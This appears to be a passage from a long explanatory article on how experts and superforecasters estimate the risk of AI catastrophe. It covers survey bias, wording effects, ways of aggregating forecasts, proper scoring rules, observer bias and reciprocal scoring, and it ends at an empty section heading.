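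Forecasters' social circles may partly explain the disagreement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. McCluskey admitted that after long discussions on a similar forum, he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype. But he also found that many superforecasters wouldn't look closely enough at that progress to understand why he disagreed. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their short-term record doesn't show that the superforecasters were less biased than the experts.

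## How much does the answer depend on how experts are asked?

Two surveys of different groups can give very different results even when the question is almost the same. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a lightly adapted version, and their median before the event was between 40% and 60%. The change in wording was slight and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people who choose to attend such an event are often already worried about AI risk.

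### Who answers, and who doesn't

Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by inviting as many recently published researchers as they could find. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sent at least four reminders, but 85% of the researchers they reached didn't respond.

To check for bias, the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. These gaps probably had little effect on the risk figures. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median (10%), so more responses from that group would, if anything, have raised the result.

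Demographic checks can't detect a bias in opinion, and a small one could change the headline figure. When asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. If 17.3% of invited researchers with that view responded, compared with 12.7% of the others, only half of all those invited would hold it, and any larger bias would put the true median below 5%. A true median of zero would require a much larger bias. At least 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero, so researchers with that view would have to be about 1.8 times as likely to respond as the others.

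Other evidence suggests the bias is modest. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. An earlier edition, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had a higher response rate (21%) and the same median probability of extremely bad outcomes (5%).

A more direct check is to press non-respondents for an answer. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), tried this with 28 people, but only three answered, too few to show much. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, 12 replied, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

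Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected similar objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions. He complained that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply, which fits the low response rate among highly cited researchers. She also criticised the survey for leaving out AI ethics conferences.

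Dietterich's complaint is fair, but the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The question that included it, about extremely bad outcomes, had a mean of 9%, which is lower than the means of 14% to 19% for the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which didn't include it.

Some critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders concerned about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction. AI Impacts adds that funding was easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents, to reduce bias. The funding is a reason to check the questions carefully, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

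### Small changes in wording

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

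Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the question about losing control had the highest median answer, as it did in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The difference between medians of 5% and 10% exaggerates the effect, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. The means differ by only about a fifth.

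Wording had a larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The form of the question also mattered. When respondents had to name the year in which the probability would reach 50%, they expected machines that could do every task in 17 years. When they had to give probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied 34 years.

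### Percentages or "1 in X"

The format in which people state a probability can matter even more. As part of the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier AI figure.

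The researchers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect. It also doesn't show that the lower figures are more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 13,000 between now and 2100. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million still looks too low for all causes combined. Many of the graduates probably had no firm probability in mind and based their answers on the scale they were shown.

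Experts may be less suggestible. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought so, because most of the tournament's experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would divide a forecast by 600. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reply to the idea that people merely rounded up, but a weaker reply to the worry that a percentage scale makes 5% feel like a small number.

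### One round or several

In a single-round survey, nobody corrects a respondent who misreads the question. If people misread it in different ways, their errors partly cancel out. In a Delphi study, experts can learn from one another and correct misunderstandings, but they can also spread them. Before revising their forecasts, the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues saw charts of the panel's answers, other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. An expert who misread the financial threshold as $20 billion a year could therefore have passed the mistake on to others.

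Statistically, the danger is that errors become correlated. If *n* experts have errors with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Suppose 100 experts are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average forecast is typically wrong by only one point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically wrong by about five points, and adding more experts would not bring that below five. Discussion might make the panel agree more without making it more accurate.

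Experts' answers to single-round surveys aren't fully independent, since AI researchers read many of the same papers and news stories. In Delphi studies, anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest. The better method depends on whether the greater danger is that experts misunderstand the question or that they copy one another. For a question with ten kinds of harm and an unfamiliar threshold, there is a good case for at least one round of clarification before anyone gives a number.

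### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first report made a different kind of error by misdescribing what the experts had forecast. No official statistic could show which of LEAP's three scenarios for AI progress had come true, so the organisers planned to have the panel vote on it in December 2030. They asked each panellist what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

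Forecasting an option's share of a vote is different from forecasting its probability of winning. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed out this problem in November 2025, the organisers corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

To turn the vote share into a probability, one would have to know how the panel would vote in each case. Suppose 80% would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 10% would choose it otherwise. An expected vote share of 23% then implies a probability *p* of about 19%:

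0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.23

If the shares were instead 70% and 20%, the probability would be 6%. Estimates that use the 23% as a probability are therefore unreliable, including the estimate that rapid progress accounts for about three-quarters of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030. At a probability of 6%, rapid progress would account for about 40% of that risk, if the risk with rapid progress and the risk without it were both unchanged.

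A later LEAP question avoids the ambiguity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Their answers are probabilities, though still forecasts of opinion.

### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 11.2% and the median is 1%. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which are about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0088, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

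The three methods respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.2% | 11.2% | 19.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 0.35% | 1.3% |

The mean is a natural choice for someone who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. However, it barely changes if an expert answers one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to such differences, but one very confident sceptic can lower it a lot, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. The median is largely unaffected by extreme answers in either direction, which is useful when those answers are careless but not when they come from the best-informed people.

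Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), for example, answered a question about AI as a possible precursor of existential risk with 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The mean is 17.3% and the median 13%, but the group published 9.7%. It called this the geometric mean of the probabilities, which would be 8.7%, but the published figure matches the geometric mean of the odds. One member wavered between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about polling themselves and taking the geometric mean, which would be 2%.

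### Giving better forecasters more weight

All three methods give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of "seed questions" about quantities that the researchers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three estimates, which they judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

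Each expert then receives two scores. The calibration score shows how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were accurate. With 20 seed questions, about 18 true values should fall between the expert's low and high values. If only ten do, the score is close to zero. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The final forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' forecasts.

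In the five-expert example, the combined forecast would fall from 11.2% to 1.5% if the expert who said 50% failed the test and the others received equal weights. If the two most sceptical experts failed instead, it would rise to 18.7%.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts were considerably more informative than equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated, and they did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines the two scores. This is fairly strong evidence for the method, although Cooke developed it and so is not a neutral judge.

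The form of the seed questions also matters. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates, either by giving values for fixed probabilities, as in Cooke's method, or by giving probabilities for fixed ranges. When the same people took the test again, the correlation between their first and second accuracy scores was 0.58 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed ranges. Asking for values therefore seems to identify skilled forecasters better, though some participants found it confusing and gave values in an impossible order.

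Suitable seed questions are harder to find for AI disasters. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* credits conservation biologists with important innovations in structured expert elicitation, but they can often check their estimates later by counting the animals. Researchers could test AI experts on next year's cybercrime losses or test scores, but skill at those questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Such a test also might not settle the main disagreement, because the XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions, so weights based on those questions might favour neither group.

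### Why do LEAP and the Delphi panel disagree?

LEAP's medians imply a probability of about 16% that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for a catastrophe by September 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi panel's definition of a catastrophe has the same financial threshold but a far higher death threshold, so one would expect its figure to be lower.

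The Delphi figure is a mean, which could explain the whole difference. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the means were about 1.8 to 3.2 times the medians. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, their median would be between 7% and 12%.

The Delphi figure is also for a scenario in which nobody adds new precautions, whereas LEAP's forecasters could take likely precautions into account. In the Delphi scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the figure falls to 12%. An expert who accepted both Delphi figures and thought the two scenarios equally likely would give about 17% overall, almost the same as LEAP's 16%.

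Definitions probably matter too, but it is hard to say how much. LEAP's question requires a single event, while the Delphi panel considered ten kinds of harm over five years, including a "total surveillance state". Each expert gave one probability for all ten kinds, so the intangible harms can't be separated out. Intangible harms may account for most of the estimated risk from power centralisation but less of the risk from dangerous capabilities, which include weapons design and cyber-offence. The severity scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up to "catastrophic" or down to "severe".

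Selection may have raised the Delphi figure further. Saeri and colleagues report that 163 of the 826 people they invited from a database or on a colleague's recommendation completed the survey. The other 109 respondents presumably came through a public self-nomination form or targeted outreach. Volunteers may be unusually worried about AI, especially about the risks they specialise in. LEAP's panel covers a wider range of professions, but that may matter less than it seems, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between professions, at least in forecasts of AI progress.

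The LEAP figure may also be too low. One of Samotsvety's forecasters noted that Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. Both thresholds are higher than LEAP's, and the period ends only about a year later. Metaculus forecasters aren't a panel of AI risk specialists, so worried specialists are unlikely to be the only reason the Delphi figure is higher than LEAP's.

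## How are forecasts scored, and what can be done when no outcome is available?

Researchers can use surveys to measure how much two panels' forecasts differ, but they need outcomes to tell which panel forecasts better. For ordinary questions, such as whether a government will fall this year, they wait for the outcome and grade each probability with a scoring rule. This method works much less well for rare disasters and doesn't work at all for extinction.

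### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Some researchers double these figures, including Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. The two versions are easy to confuse. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* writes out the doubled formula for a 60% forecast that Syria's President Assad would stay in power, but gives the undoubled result.

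The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so that higher scores are better. With the minus sign, a 60% forecast scores −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 if the event happens and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 if it doesn't.

Both rules reward honesty. Take a forecaster who privately believes that an event has a 10% probability and wonders what to say in public. The table gives the average score they should expect for four possible answers, along with the result under a cruder rule that doesn't square the difference:

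| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Unsquared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1000 | infinite | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.0925 | 0.346 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.1000 | 0.362 | 0.26 |

Under the first two rules, the forecaster does best by giving their real belief. Under the cruder rule, they do best by saying 0%, because the event probably won't happen. For a belief *q* and a stated probability *p*, the expected Brier score is:

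*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *p* equals *q*. The expected logarithmic score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is also lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call rules with this property "proper".

### Calibration

Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. If someone gives a probability of 10% on 1,000 occasions, the event should happen on about 100 of them. But a calibrated forecaster may still be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be well calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning, but nobody could use those forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. A skilled forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities on the days when it does rain. The Brier score reflects both qualities, and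 researchers can split it to measure each one separately.

Calibration is hard to check for low probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance and is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true probability is only 0.1%, that chance is 90%. A record of 100 non-events therefore fits both possibilities fairly well.

### One per cent or one in a thousand?

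Forecasts of AI disasters come with far fewer trials. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, and both think the risk is constant and independent from year to year. After ten years without a disaster, the second forecaster looks slightly better:

- Probability of ten quiet years at 1% a year: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%
- Probability of ten quiet years at 0.1% a year: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%

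The evidence favours the lower forecast by 99.0 to 90.4, or about 1.1 to 1. An observer who first thought both forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the lower forecast a probability of 52%. It would take about 254 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by 10 to 1. A single year with a disaster would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, which would cancel out the evidence from all 254 years.

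The scores show the same imbalance:

| | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, quiet year | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |
| Brier score, year with a disaster | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| Logarithmic score, quiet year | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Logarithmic score, year with a disaster | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

After a quiet year, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ so little that almost anything else in a tournament will outweigh the difference. On an ordinary question about an event that doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 41% loses 0.0081 more than one who says 40%, which is as much as the more worried forecaster loses in 82 quiet years. Even after a disaster, the two forecasters' Brier scores barely differ, because both are close to the maximum of 1.

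For this reason, Karger and colleagues recommended the logarithmic score for existential risks in their 2022 proposal for better forecasting tournaments. Its penalty has no maximum, so if a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, no later forecasts can offset the penalty. The drawback is that one careless 0% can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

Karger and colleagues also argue that a score shouldn't punish underestimates of a disaster more than overestimates, even though missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. Such a score would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Policymakers can instead allow for the difference in harm when they decide what to do. This seems right, since a government can choose to act on a 1% risk, but it can't easily recover a forecaster's real estimate from an inflated one.

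### What quiet years can rule out

An absence of disasters sets a loose upper limit on the risk. According to the "rule of three", if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. If the probability were 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no events would be only about 5%, because *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

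It would therefore take 300 quiet years to rule out annual risks above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out those above 0.1%. The rule is inexact for short periods, but the exact limit after ten quiet years is still 26% a year, far above both the 1% and 0.1% forecasts.

Counting conversations instead of years gives an AI company a smaller number but no more evidence about the annual risk. If a chatbot has 365 billion conversations in a year without causing a disaster, the limit is 3 in 365 billion per conversation. At 365 billion conversations a year, that allows three disasters a year, the same limit that one year without a disaster gives.

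The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. Developers replace their models every few months, so a quiet decade with weaker systems sets no firm limit on the danger from stronger ones. The same assumption affects the comparison between 1% and 0.1%. A forecaster who expects the risk to rise steeply after 2035 loses almost nothing if earlier years are quiet.

### Good scores and bad tails

Some forecasts concern a quantity, such as the number of deaths from AI accidents next year, and give a probability for every possible value. The largest values form the "tail" of the forecast. Two forecasters might agree almost exactly about every outcome up to 1,000 deaths, but one gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a disaster with a million deaths, and the other gives it 1 in 100,000. In a typical year they will get almost identical scores, even though the possible disaster adds 1,000 expected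 deaths to the first forecast and ten to the second.

Hannaoui's *A Primer on Tail Calibration* explains a mathematical result showing that this problem affects proper scoring rules in general. Someone who knew the true probabilities could copy them up to some very high value and replace the rest with a tail of a quite different shape. By starting the replacement far enough out, they could bring the expected score as close as they liked to that of a perfect forecast. Scores that count only values above a chosen threshold, a natural remedy, have the same weakness.

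A forecaster can also have a better overall record because they ignored rare, extreme outcomes. Hannaoui gives an invented example of two forecasters who predict a range for the mortgage default rate in each of 24 months around the 2008 financial crisis. The first forecaster's range contains the true rate in 83% of the months, and the second's in 80%. But the months the first forecaster missed were the four months of acute crisis, when a bad forecast did the most damage.

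Hannaoui describes a more direct test, by Allen and colleagues (2025), which looks only at outcomes above a high threshold. It checks whether such outcomes happen as often as the forecasts implied, and whether their sizes match the forecasts when they happen. A higher threshold makes the test more relevant to disasters but leaves fewer cases to test. If only 1% of 1,000 past outcomes exceed the threshold, ten cases remain. The test can't be applied to AI disasters that kill a million people, because none has happened.

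Tournaments with many questions about unlikely events therefore favor anyone who expects little to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the XPT's short-term questions, notes that simple statistical rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Forecasts that no survivor can score

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, so scoring gives forecasters no incentive to be honest. The Brier score is normally proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. But a forecaster can only be scored on this question if extinction hasn't happened, and the score is then *p*², where *p* is the forecast probability of extinction. Since lower scores are better, someone who believes the risk is 10% would do best to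 say 0%, and so would someone who believes it is 90%.

Astral Codex Ten raised the possibility that this might bias superforecasters' estimates downwards, since they are used to competing for scores, while experts might care more about their reputations. The XPT avoided the most obvious form of the problem by paying for other things, but superforecasters could have kept their habits from earlier tournaments.

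Extinction also distorts the historical record. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have one dangerous accident with a new technology, and half of these accidents wipe out everyone in the civilisation. Historians in the 500 surviving civilisations will all record one accident and no extinction. If they estimate the danger by counting past extinctions, they will put it at zero, when it was 50%. This is an observation bias, because accidents that cause extinction leave no one to record them.

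People disagree about how far this bias weakens the evidence from humanity's survival. Some think survival is no evidence either way, because anyone who looks back will find that their species survived, whether the risk was 0.1% a year or 1%. Others think it still favours the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast. In the philosopher John Leslie's example, 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner wouldn't be there to think about it if anyone had hit, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The second view is more convincing for people who wrote down both forecasts before the quiet years began. But ten years of survival favour the lower forecast by only 1.1 to 1, so the dispute makes little practical difference over such a short period.

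The bias is also much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could still record it. For extinction, the most useful evidence is how close past accidents came to disaster and what stopped them. The historians in the example could learn a lot from finding that their accident ended harmlessly only because one valve happened to stick.

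### Warnings that prevent the disaster

When people act on a warning and no serious failure follows, it can also be hard to tell whether the warning was right. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only minor faults occurred on 1 January 2000.

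One reading is that the repairs prevented serious failures. Engineers found real faults when they set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems. Another reading is that the danger was exaggerated, since countries such as Italy, which started late and spent relatively little, also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old custom-built software and received corrected products from international suppliers. Both readings are probably partly right. The faults were real, but many organisations could have fixed the less important ones after they appeared.

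The quiet New Year is weak evidence about whether the danger was real or exaggerated. Suppose the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing serious failures if the danger was real, and there was a 99% chance of a quiet day anyway if it was exaggerated. A quiet day would then be only 1.1 times as likely if the danger was exaggerated as if it was real. The comparison between countries is more informative, despite its flaws, because some did much less to prevent the problem.

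Forecasters can protect themselves by giving two probabilities in advance, one in case people heed the warning and one in case they ignore it. Only the probability whose condition is met can be scored. For example, if governments adopt strong precautions against AI before 2030, nobody will be able to score the "business as usual" forecasts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

### Paying people to predict each other

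When no outcome is available, researchers can score a forecast against other people's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two teams that have no contact. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If they expect the other team to be skilled and work hard, their best guess at that team's answer should be close to their own best guess at the truth.

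The method can fail if nobody does careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if they all know that at least one of the three always does the careful work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, the others can win only by doing it too.

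In June 2021, the team tested the method on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and COVID-19 deaths in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The third had a lottery for its prizes, so accuracy earned nothing. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

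| Reward | Best guess | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly, and clearly better than the lottery. It did slightly worse when the researchers also graded the ranges people gave around those guesses. These results are good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But anyone could look up recent figures for these questions, and the answers arrived within four weeks. Forecasters of AI disasters have no such figures, so they are much more likely to share the same mistake.

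In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The forecasters had to imagine that each policy took effect immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Their answers were therefore estimates of the effect of imposing a policy, which ordinary conditional forecasts leave unclear. The two teams' rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings would do relatively little, but gave less support to their ranking of a stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy.

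Their forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly three times that many deaths by the end of September. The actual 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters considered plausible, and forecasting a total is a different task from ranking policies. Still, the result shows that skilled people with an incentive to agree can be badly wrong as a group.

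### Agreement is not truth

The mathematical argument for reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is as likely to be too high as too low. If everyone's information points to a risk ten times below the true one, the two teams will agree on the wrong figure and still win their prizes. A forecaster who discovered the true figure would lose money by reporting it, unless they expected the other team to discover it too. Larger teams reduce this problem when the discovery is a public document that any member might find, but not when the whole profession has overlooked the same thing.

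Forecasters can also misreport their beliefs to match their peers. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Their reasons varied, and they estimated the difference at only 15% on average. The temptation to match other people's answers could be greater in forecasts about AI. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was 10%, but expected the other team's median to be 0.4%, would have a financial incentive to report 0.4%. The XPT reduced this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's.

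In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They suggest trusting scores based on this agreement only where they have proved useful, for example by reducing random variation or predicting things researchers can later check. This standard is sensible, but no one can yet apply it to forecasts for 2100.

### The Bayesian truth serum

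Several methods try to reward honest answers without rewarding conformity. In the method from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), each person reports only their own opinion. The organiser works out what that opinion implies about someone else's likely answer and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule. This requires the organiser to know how different people's opinions are usually related. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) develops another approach for cases where nobody can observe the outcome.

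The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people for the missing information. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* receives this score, where higher is better:

ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *α* × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x* is the share of people who chose an answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p* is the person's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second part, a sum over every possible answer *j*, rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one. The organiser chooses the weight *α*, which must be above zero.

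Suppose 100 experts say whether they think the risk of some AI disaster is above 1%. Forty say yes, and on average they predict that 35% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no and predict 20%. If everyone in each camp makes the same prediction and *α* is 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Group's prediction (geometric mean) | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
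| Yes | 40% | 25% | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

The minority scores higher because its view was more common than people had predicted. A method that paid people to match the majority would have rewarded the majority instead.

The sceptics couldn't have known in advance that they would score better by lying and saying yes. People usually take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, as both camps did here. Each person therefore expects the group to underestimate how common their own view is, and expects to score best by giving it. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people would all draw the same conclusions from the same opinions. The last condition is doubtful for AI risk, where experts and superforecasters have read each other's arguments and still interpret them differently.

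The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, which found that the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But honest answers can still be wrong. If the 40 experts who said yes had all read the same mistaken article, the method would reward them just as much.

### Better predictors gave lower estimates

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, and the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found this pattern for catastrophe and extinction from every source it asked about, not only AI. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, compares the top fifth of each group with the group as a whole. These are the medians for 2100:

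| Forecast | All superforecasters | Top fifth | All AI experts | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting people carries over to predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower figures. Hadshar mentions some evidence that the two skills go together over short periods, but nobody knows whether they do over decades. The top fifth of the experts was also only five people, so one or two unusual answers could have changed their median a lot.

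At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that many people assume others think roughly as they do. A superforecaster who makes this assumption and puts the risk of extinction at 0.4% will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, while one who makes it and puts the risk at 20% will be far off. The first forecaster's high score shows only that their opinion is typical, and it would be just as high if the typical opinion were wrong.

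Superforecasters' familiarity with one another may also have helped them. They predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts did, and did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

Accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't support the lower estimates either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the XPT's short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. So the lower estimates from participants who best predicted each other's forecasts deserve at most a little extra weight. A stronger test will be possible after 2030 and 2050, when more of the tournament's questions resolve and the institute can check whether those participants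 also predicted events well.

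## How accurate have forecasts about AI been so far?

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve on tests more slowly than it did. But in a large trial of how much AI helps people with practical work, they expected it to help more than it did. Hardly any of their forecasts of serious harm have reached the date when they can be checked, so their record is better evidence of how well they predict AI's abilities than of how well they predict disasters.

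### Four surprises in the XPT

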